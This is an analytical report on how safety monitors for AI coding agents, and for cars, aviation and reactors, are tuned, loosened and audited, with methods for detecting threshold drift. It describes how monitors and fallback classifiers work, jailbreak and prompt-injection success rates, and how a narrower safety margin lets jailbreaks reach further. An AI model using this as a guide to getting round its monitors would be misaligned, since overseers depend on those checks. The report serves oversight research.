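After a block, the agent usually retries in a safer way. Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session bring back manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, nobody can give that approval, so the program ends. A false alarm causes only one retry in most sessions, but it can end an unattended job if it is the block that reaches either limit.

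A fixed limit of 20 blocks is also stricter for long sessions. Suppose an agent takes a safe action every ten seconds, and the classifier checks each one and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, independently. In a seven-hour run, the agent would get about 10 wrongful blocks on average and have less than a 1% chance of reaching 20. In a 14-hour run, the average would be about 20 and the chance of reaching the limit about 54%. As agents work for longer, more of them will stop for this reason unless the classifier improves or Anthropic changes the limit. A limit on blocks per 1,000 actions would avoid the problem, though it might also let a persistent agent make a larger number of dangerous attempts.

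Some blocks don't allow a retry. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted environment, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Blocks can also prevent expensive mistakes. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example to promote the feature, but one such block could save more than many retries cost.

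Counting blocks doesn't show how often the classifier stops unsafe actions, because some blocks may be false alarms. Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May, which Vorwerck calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If Gusto's sessions typically include about that many, false alarms alone could explain the figure. Kunsman's judgment that the blocks were sensible is better evidence, but it is one user's experience. Gusto could have people label a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were unsafe.

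OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. It works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network, and must request approval for anything beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews these requests in place of the user. Sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Claw Times reports that in OpenAI's own use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, and Codex found a safer path by itself after more than half of the rejections. At those rates, the reviewer would reject nine of every 1,000 requests and fewer than five would need a person, which is consistent with the 200-fold reduction.

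Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under its old default. The Claude Code figure measures working time, while the Codex figure counts stops for approval, and each is relative to that product's own earlier default. The two figures therefore don't show that Codex's reviewer is 20 times better at avoiding interruptions.

Neither figure measures how often the reviewer misses a harmful action. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with the reviewer on, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. The reviewer seems to stop many attacks, but a competitor paid for the tests, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

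OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises customers who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for example by giving the agent a scratch folder, rather than make the reviewer more permissive. Widening the sandbox also reduces monitoring, but only where mistakes should do little damage.

Reviews use computing even when they approve everything. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked why the reviewer accounted for far more of their company's activity than the models the company had selected, and whether this counted towards paid usage. In August, Anthropic stopped charging for its classifier's extra computing on most plans. This removes one reason to turn the monitor off, since users who pay for every check can save money by having fewer.

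### OpenAI's switch to a weaker model

OpenAI can also let a task continue on a weaker model. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) said that the company might automatically route requests with an elevated cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT‑5.3‑Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, and described the safeguards as a precaution.

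OpenAI also expected false alarms, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from an attacker. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate security work while the company calibrated them. Users could verify their identity to reduce the disruption.

At first, a user could lose the stronger model without knowing it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer says Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The switch later happened again, even though the customer had verified their identity. In a discussion that usefulposter started on the same site, a commenter blamed, without giving evidence, a bug that had wrongly flagged some users and seemed to have been fixed. The forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*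 quotes a statement that OpenAI planned to add notices. By April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, by the software developer Daniel Vaughan (2026), described a notice in the product and a log field that named the model.

Repeated flags could send every request from an account to the weaker model, whatever its subject. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Daniel Vaughan (2026) counts at least ten substantial complaints on the project's public issue tracker between April and July. Vaughan lists complaints from people who were reworking a user interface, entering a machine-learning competition or building a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. One user said that false alarms had also blocked the identity check meant to solve the problem.

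These complaints can't provide a false-alarm rate. Most wrongly flagged users probably never file a report, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the classifier examined, and a user's claim to be harmless is hard to verify. The complaints do suggest that the classifier reacts to features that innocent and dangerous work share, such as code that handles passwords.

The safeguards also failed to block some prohibited requests in testing. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's safety report on the model, which states that outside testers found six complete jailbreaks that worked across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute found another after ten hours of work. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI needed better information about its users or a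 better classifier to reduce the complaints without making such attacks easier.

Identity checks can supply some of that information. If verified security professionals are much less likely to be attackers, the break-even rule justifies a higher threshold for them, even when they send the same request as a stranger. But Vaughan reports that some applicants waited weeks for verification.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the takeover so that an additional check pauses the response, which continues if the system finds it safe. Some users can choose to retry with a faster but less capable model instead of waiting, and OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user. Account-level checks still apply, and new activity that looks risky can extend them.

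The penalty can be much larger for companies that use the API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can suspend access to a model when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If the company has not given each of its users a separate identifier, everyone in the organisation may lose access. The appeals instructions mention a seven-day period, so a firm with 200 developers could lose 1,000 developer-days of access over a working week because of a false alarm about one person, rather than five developer-days.

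OpenAI says only that it expects the API safeguards to affect "a small portion of traffic". It has better data, including how many accounts it restricted, for how long, and how many restrictions it reversed on appeal. It could also count the restricted users it later approved for Trusted Access. That count would be a rough minimum for the number of legitimate users its monitor had stopped, because it would miss those who never applied.

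## Cases in which a safety trigger was changed because it fired too often

Operators rarely publish changes to their safety monitors, so most cases in which a monitor was loosened are not public. Four cases are documented well enough to examine. Uber made its test cars wait a second before emergency braking. US aviation officials suppressed most of an altitude warning on Guam. Tesla switched off automatic braking on cars that were braking without cause, and Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5.

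| | Cost that prompted the change | Who made it | What they knew about added misses | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, before March 2018 | Needless violent braking | Its self-driving division | Relied on the test driver to catch them | Explanation to investigators after a death |
| Guam, 1995 | Nuisance alerts to controllers | Local radar facility, with regional approval | No documented estimate | Software settings, but no written agreement |
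| Tesla, October 2021 | Cars braking without cause | The manufacturer | Accepted a short period without automatic braking | Recall filing within a week |
| Fable 5, August 2026 | Harmless questions going to a weaker model | Anthropic | Checked that harmful requests generally still triggered it | Public announcement without a miss rate |

### Uber's one-second pause

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It recognised an emergency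 only 1.2 seconds before impact.

When the software detected a hazard, Uber's design delayed hard braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the test driver took over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

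Removing the pause alone would probably have done little to prevent the pedestrian's death. Uber had also designed the car not to brake hard when its permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, which was already the case when the pause began. Without the pause, the driver would have heard the alert a second earlier, at about the time she looked up anyway.

Hard braking from the moment the car recognised the emergency would have helped more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph under Uber's limit on how abruptly braking could build up, and about 22 mph under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be technically reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to the combination of the pause, the decision not to brake when braking could only soften a collision,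 and the lack of other protection.

Uber had removed some of that other protection for reasons unrelated to false alarms. In 2018 KQED reported, from the investigators' preliminary findings, that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". That explanation doesn't fit the car's factory-installed braking. Uber disabled that system because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module couldn't rank competing commands. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing priorities with Volvo.

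Losing the factory system may have mattered more than the pause. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, that system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

Uber removed the second human monitor for yet another reason. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to follow the car's path on a laptop and log unusual events. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made the logging simpler. On the night of the crash, the driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, which a second person in the car would probably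 have noticed.

Every Uber car had an inward-facing camera, so the company could have measured how often its drivers looked away. Managers mostly checked the video after somebody had reported an infraction, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. The company recorded only the checks that found an infraction, so nobody could calculate how common the problem was, even though the one-second pause depended on an attentive driver.

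When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car. This time it also tested how the pause affected false alarms, shortening it in steps before removing it, and reported no increase. Its original worry may still have been justified, because the cars now drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

### Guam's one-mile ring

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night flew into a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radar facility had minimum safe altitude warning software, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low so that they can warn its pilots. The software produced no alert for this flight.

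According to NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the alert system covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed it in 1990. New software, in use from February 1995, suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. This left a ring one nautical mile wide, far from the runway, with 3.6% of the original area.

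The Guam facility asked for the change, the FAA's regional office approved it, and the agency's technical centre wrote the software. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at all three reportedly agreed to use the software temporarily, until they found a better solution to the nuisance alarms. No document records that agreement. FAA rules allowed temporary suppression but called for a brief written report. The agency could not give investigators the specific reasons for the change. FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a later account of the crash, attributes the change to "reliability concerns".

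The temporary setting stayed in place through two inspections and a software update. Evaluators noticed it in July 1995 but listed it as information only, because the FAA had no established policy for operating the system. The next software version, in April 1996, had the same ring. A second evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it. The evaluators may have come to regard the setting as normal, as Vaughan would predict, or they may have overlooked it.

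Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored full coverage with adjusted settings that produced fewer false alerts. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, full coverage from February 1995 until the crash would have produced about 16,000. If each had taken a controller 30 seconds (an assumed figure), the total would have been about 133 hours of staff time over two and a half years. The original settings presumably produced more alarms, but the FAA could evidently have improved them much sooner.

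It is less certain that the warning would have saved the aircraft. In a simulation with the suppression removed, the alert came 64 seconds before impact. In that time, a controller at the radar facility would have had to notice it and call the tower, and the tower would have had to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time. But the crew had heard automatic warnings from the aircraft's own equipment, and nine seconds before impact the first officer dismissed one about the rate of descent with "okay". Controllers who were used to 18 false alarms a day might have responded slowly too.

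Even so, a small chance of preventing the crash would have justified the alarms. If the warning had a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, it would have saved about 23 lives on average, in exchange for those 133 hours. The investigators named the crew's errors as the probable cause and the suppressed warning as a contributing cause.

### Tesla's false braking

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to a limited group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving feature. The next morning, drivers began reporting collision warnings and automatic braking when there was no obstacle. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the problem to a lost connection between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The fault could make the car misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles.

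Tesla classified the false alarms as a safety defect because they could cause rear-end collisions. It recalled 11,704 vehicles, though Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021* puts the number at 11,728. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored older software, or did both. Engineers found the cause by Sunday evening. On Monday, Tesla began sending out a fix and turned the features back on in cars that had installed it. When Tesla filed the report on Friday, all but 17 cars had the new software.

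Switching off a car's automatic braking for a day adds little risk on average. If all the recalled cars went without it for a day and drove 30 miles each, they would cover about 350,000 miles. If automatic braking prevents one crash every 5 million miles (an invented rate), the expected number of additional crashes is 0.07. Guam's controllers also lost a warning for what was meant to be a short time. Tesla turned its feature back on with the fix, but the ring on Guam stayed in place until after the crash.

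The recall filing gives a precise timeline but not the number of false braking events or the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it. Tesla reports that its testers could no longer reproduce the fault, but not whether they checked that the cars still braked for real obstacles. This omission matters less than it would if Tesla had changed the braking threshold, because the fix restored a broken connection. If Tesla had instead made the braking slightly less sensitive, drivers would have had no immediate problem to report.

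### Changes that no accident brings to light

The public knows about Uber's pause and Guam's ring because people died. Cases that become known this way can show how loosening a monitor might contribute to an accident, but not how often it does. Suppose that 60% of radar sites suppress some of their alerts, and that this has no effect on crashes. Investigators would still find suppressed alerts at about 60% of the radar sites involved in crashes, and readers of each report could take the suppression for part of the cause. Testing whether suppression contributes to crashes would also require knowing how common it is at sites that had no crash.

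After the Guam crash, the FAA rechecked the altitude warning at all 193 sites that had one and found a problem at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites then revealed an area at Florence, South Carolina, where alerts were suppressed without the agency's knowledge. The FAA also helped two other sites, Aspen and Palm Springs, reduce their numerous low-altitude alarms.

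Suppression as extensive as Guam's therefore seems to have been unusual, but smaller gaps existed unnoticed. The NTSB chronology doesn't explain how the gap at Florence arose, so that gap may have had nothing to do with nuisance alarms. One site in 23 is also a weak basis for an estimate. Even if the FAA chose the sites at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 22%.

Cases in which a trigger was loosened successfully are harder to find, because a team that halves its false alarms without causing harm has no accident to explain and usually no duty to report the change. Companies announce some changes that their customers will welcome, but they tend to do so on the day of the change, before anyone can know whether the trigger now misses more real dangers.

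### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, the older, weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so it could release the model safely and quickly. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8.

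Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the design, using cybersecurity as the example. The classifier stops requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin is there partly because the classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, but it also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Somebody who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the harmless requests in the margin, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. The break-even formula treats each request separately, so it leaves out the fact that stopping a harmless request can make a dangerous one nearby harder to reach, even if stopping it isn't otherwise worthwhile.

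Safety takeovers also made it hard for outside evaluators to tell which model they had measured. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. Most evaluators used the API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback. The safeguards also lowered Anthropic's own results. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 scores zero on the tasks in two benchmarks where its safeguards intervened.

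Willison describes a "huge outcry" over the hidden limits on frontier language-model work. Anthropic responded by making flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. This change did not by itself loosen the monitor. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals.

### Tighter in July, looser in August

The first documented threshold change made the classifiers stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

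Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

Anthropic said the danger was small because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It also had a strong reason to tighten the classifier whether or not the conclusion was right, because it had lost its newest product for nearly three weeks. After outsiders documented a miss and a government acted on it, Anthropic tightened the classifier within weeks.

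On 7 August Anthropic loosened its biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should stop, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could answer many more everyday health questions and give clinicians more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

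The overall reduction in fallbacks is unclear because Anthropic hasn't published biology's share of them. The change would cut a 5% rate to about 2.9% if biology had accounted for half of the sessions with a fallback at launch, but only to about 4.6% if it had accounted for a tenth. The stricter cybersecurity classifier would have raised the rate again in the meantime.

Anthropic says it checked for added misses and verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could serve good or bad ends. That is more than the record shows for Uber or Guam, but "generally" could mean 99% of such requests or 90%, and Anthropic gives no miss rate from before or after the change. The miss rate can't be worked out from the 85% figure either. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 old fallbacks involved a dangerous request. The new classifier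 would stop about 150 of the 1,000, and those could include all ten dangerous requests or only five.

Anthropic says the update improved the classifier and also moved its boundary to let more through. Moving the boundary creates a risk that an ordinary miss rate would not capture. With a narrower margin, a jailbreak that reached only textbook biology in June might reach something more useful in August. To measure this, Anthropic would have to run the same jailbreak attempts against both versions and publish the results.

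In July, Anthropic gave a figure for the misses it had fixed but described the added false alarms only in words. In August it did the reverse. Both times, the figure covered the error that people had complained about. The August change may well have been a recalibration, since the company could have measured both errors privately, but outsiders can't tell, as with Waymo's revised confirmation requests.

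The 85% figure also changed meaning. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement Anthropic says the classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. For example, if 900 of 1,000 old fallbacks came from such questions and the other 100 came from professional research that remains blocked, an 85% drop in the first group would reduce the total by only 76.5%.

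### Later releases

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards too. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Writing exploits, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still triggered a fallback.

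Anthropic also describes this change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same as 60% fewer interventions. Suppose the old classifier intervened 100 times where the new one would intervene 40 times, and 30 of the old interventions stopped somebody from looking for vulnerabilities. Those 30 were correct under the old rules, and allowing the work removes them without making the classifier any more accurate. Only the other 30 avoided interventions would reflect greater accuracy. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual split.

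Anthropic loosened these safeguards as the model became more capable. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model the company had released. If a miss can now do more harm, then under the break-even rule the threshold should be stricter, unless the classifier has improved or the newly allowed work is mostly harmless. Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities is defensive work that makes software safer. Two outside organisations and an automated test by the security company Gray Swan probed the safeguards, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst misses, but it doesn't show how often lesser ones occur.

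Other safeguards became stricter. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's recorded reasoning. Such editing is a known technique for distillation, which is training a copy of a model on its outputs. Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk, and it is also a commercial risk because the copies can compete with Claude.

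Anthropic tightened the triggers further with Opus 5.5. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable than Opus 5, which has no biology fallback. Opus 5.5 also gained a classifier for frontier language-model development. A virologist who asks Opus 5.5 a question that Opus 5 would have answered directly can now trigger a takeover, and Opus 5 then gives the answer. The virologist misses the newer model's improvement but loses nothing they had before.

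Anthropic loosened safeguards where customers complained of false alarms, and tightened them where a new model was more capable or where a missed detection threatened its business, so these changes do not fit a steady drift towards looser monitors. However, the history covers only a few months at one company and comes mostly from the company's own announcements.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. Business customers objected. With Fable 5.1, eligible business customers can have their data deleted immediately until Anthropic has a system ready that stores it under their own control. This protects their privacy, but unless they keep copies, nobody can later run the same requests through the old and new classifiers to count what each one missed.

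## How threshold drift could be tracked

An operator whose takeover rate halves may have built a better system, moved it to easier work, loosened the monitor or changed what it counts. The rate alone can't tell these apart, but one more measurement can separate any two of them:

| Possible explanations | What to measure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Better system or easier work | Old and new systems on the same tasks | Only a better system takes fewer dangerous actions |
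| Better system or looser monitor | Old and new monitors on the same recorded actions | Only a looser monitor misses more |
| Better system or changed definition | The raw log, recounted under the old definition | The fall disappears if only the definition changed |
| Easier work or looser monitor | Takeover rates within each type of task | Easier work alone leaves them about the same |
| Easier work or changed definition | The mix of tasks before and after | Only easier work changes the mix |
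| Looser monitor or changed definition | All stops in the raw log, reported or not | Only a looser monitor reduces them |

Several causes can also act at once, and an operator can then adjust for them one at a time. Suppose reported takeovers fall from 120 to 60 per 10,000 actions between January and June (invented figures). Counting June's log under January's definition gives 80. Weighting June's tasks to match January's mix raises that to 90, and running January's monitor on the same actions raises it to 110. The new definition then accounts for 20 of the drop of 60, easier tasks for 10, the changed monitor for 20, and a better agent for the remaining 10. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps. The operator has to count misses to tell whether the changed monitor is looser or just more accurate.

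### A dated log of settings

The operator can make these comparisons only if it knows how the monitor was set on each date. A useful log entry records the old and new settings, who approved the change and why, and its measured effect on false alarms and misses. A temporary change also needs an end date. If the suppression of altitude warnings on Guam had had one, somebody would have had to justify it again long before the crash.

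The log should include classifier changes and exemptions as well as the threshold. If a retrained classifier gives lower scores, the monitor becomes looser even though the threshold hasn't changed. Exemptions have the same effect. For example, as more Claude Code users write rules that let commands run without a permission prompt, a log of Anthropic's own settings would miss much of the loosening.

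Process plants already log one kind of exemption. An engineer who tests or repairs a safety device, such as a valve that cuts off fuel at high pressure, may have to bypass it while the plant runs. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such devices in process plants, operators should authorise and record each bypass. The duration of bypasses matters more than their number. If two bypasses last 12 hours each and somebody forgets to remove a third for 30 days, the forgotten one accounts for 97% of the bypassed hours.

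### Replaying a fixed archive

Replay means running the same recorded cases through each new version of a monitor. The operator collects and labels safe and dangerous cases, and stores all the input the monitor had at the time. Before each release, it runs the old and new versions on the whole archive and examines every case where their outputs differ. It should also run the old version twice, because a language-model classifier can give different outputs for the same input. The differences between those two runs show how much variation to expect by chance.

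Testing both versions on the same cases makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 50 of the 500 dangerous cases in an archive and the new version misses 60. If these results came from two separate samples, the difference could easily be chance. But on the same cases, the new version might catch 4 that the old one missed and miss 14 that the old one caught. If both versions were equally likely to miss a case, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

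Developers can tune a monitor to an archive they know, so someone else should withhold part of it from them, as Apollo Research did when it retested Anthropic's coding monitor. Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate after it changed the monitor applies to the deliberately difficult attacks in that test, not to real traffic. Replaying an archive is therefore better evidence of whether a monitor has changed than of how many dangers it misses in use.

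Replay also works better for single decisions than for whole sessions, because an agent tries something else after a block, and the archive doesn't record what it would have tried if a different version had blocked it. Archives also become outdated as new models make new kinds of mistakes. An operator can add recent cases each quarter but should report results on the original ones separately, or it will no longer be able to compare new versions with earlier ones.

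### Seeded tests at airports

Replaying past cases is harder with people than with software, because people remember cases and may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake. Airports therefore use seeded tests, in which a known dangerous case appears during normal work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 work by Broadbent, who said it was already often suggested for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US airport checkpoints were about to adopt it. The defence contractor QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported Britain's regulated use of the method for over 20 years.

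Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who presses the alarm button learns immediately that it was a test, and then examines the bag again without the false image. If the screener doesn't press the button, the system records a miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million tests in which the screening system added a false threat to the image of a bag. The tests covered 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 2.9% of bags were used for them. About 100 tests per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly, as long as the average detection rate was below 90%. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, needed more reliable scores, which took 159 to 324 tests per screener,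 depending on the half-year.

The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and screeners found the items in 79% of them. Screeners who did better on the projected images were more likely to find the real items, which is good evidence that the projected images test a relevant skill. But detection rates were higher on the projected images, so those rates understate how often screeners miss real threats. About a third of the images in an earlier study looked unrealistic to screeners.

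Detection rates on the projected images rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the test images. The average screener took about 690 tests a year, and the two image libraries together contained roughly 500 objects, each shown from four angles, so a screener would have seen each object more than once a year. An operator that reuses its seeded cases could therefore record fewer misses while its staff become worse at spotting anything new. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent the real threats.

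The airport's system also did not measure false alarms, although a system that inserts complete images of harmless bags could. Another limitation is that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no test image. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep the covert tests.

A robotaxi company could test its remote staff in a similar way, by sending them recorded scenes with known answers, such as a school bus with its stop arms out. A coding tool could occasionally show users a dangerous command that cannot run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The operator can test the classifier on seeded cases without showing them to users.

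### How many tests it takes

Suppose a monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 15%. The number of seeded cases needed in each period to detect the change is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that didn't happen to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per period. With 52 cases per period, the number of real dangerous actions in Anthropic's early test, the chance of detecting this rise would be only about 12%.

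Smaller changes take far more cases to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 cases per period, but a rise from 10% to 11% takes nearly 15,000. Good monitors are also harder to track than poor ones, since a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 cases even though it is proportionally the same as a rise from 10% to 15%.

At the airport, it would take about a year to collect 680 tests from one average screener. All the screeners together took that many in less than a day. Seeded tests are therefore much better at detecting drift across a workforce than in one person.

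### Auditing what the monitor let through

Seeded tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. To find others, an operator can have people review a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed, using information the monitor lacked, such as what happened afterwards.

But misses are rare, so a simple random sample finds few of them. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the monitor lets through 9,980 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. A random audit of 500 allowed actions would find one dangerous action on average, and more than a third of such audits would find none.

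Sampling more heavily near the threshold helps find more misses. Suppose 400 of those actions scored just below it and include 12 of the 20 misses. Auditing 250 of these and 250 of the rest would find about eight misses. To estimate the total, the operator would count each miss found near the threshold as 1.6 misses and each one found elsewhere as about 38. The estimate would still be rough, because a single miss found among the rest would change it a lot.

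Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second person should check each apparent miss. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of safe actions as dangerous, a simple audit of 500 actions produces about five false misses for every real one. The operator must also record audits that find nothing, which Uber failed to do when it checked its driver videos.

### A control chart for slow changes

Comparing two long periods can delay the discovery of a change by months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates the evidence after every batch of tests. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s to detect when a machine slips out of adjustment.

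Suppose an operator runs 100 seeded tests a week and expects 10 misses. It wants to know if the rate has risen to 15, so it subtracts the midpoint, 12.5, from each week's misses and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. A total above 10 triggers an investigation. In this invented example, somebody loosens the monitor at the start of week 4:

| Week | Misses | Misses minus 12.5 | Running total |
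|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 14 | +1.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 17 | +4.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 15 | +2.5 | 12 |

No single week would trigger an alarm under a conventional limit of three standard deviations, which is 19 misses, but by week 7 the total has passed 10. With these settings, the chart would take about five weeks on average to signal a jump to 15% and would raise a false alarm roughly once a decade.

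The expected number of misses has to come from the original standard. If the operator resets that number after each approved change, the standard could loosen in small steps without triggering a signal, as happened at NASA.

### What reactor shutdowns show about counting takeovers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tracked one kind of takeover for more than 25 years. A scram is a rapid reactor shutdown that either the automatic protection system or an operator can trigger. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines the rate as

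unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours of reactor operation in those quarters.

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A rate above 3 moves a plant from green to white, above 6 to yellow and above 25 to red, with more regulatory attention at each step. The NRC based the upper two limits on risk models and set the lowest so that about 95% of plants would be green. Because a year has only 8,760 hours, a fourth scram within four quarters always takes a plant out of green. This happened to Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey in 2016, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

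The indicator counts a justified shutdown the same as a needless one. In 2000 the NRC recorded the industry's concern that counting manual scrams "could send the wrong message" and make operators hesitate when they should shut a reactor down. The agency tested a replacement for six months. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that both indicators counted the same eight scrams during the trial, but that the replacement would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams in 2000. The NRC also concluded that the replacement would not resolve the concern about hesitation, and kept the original.

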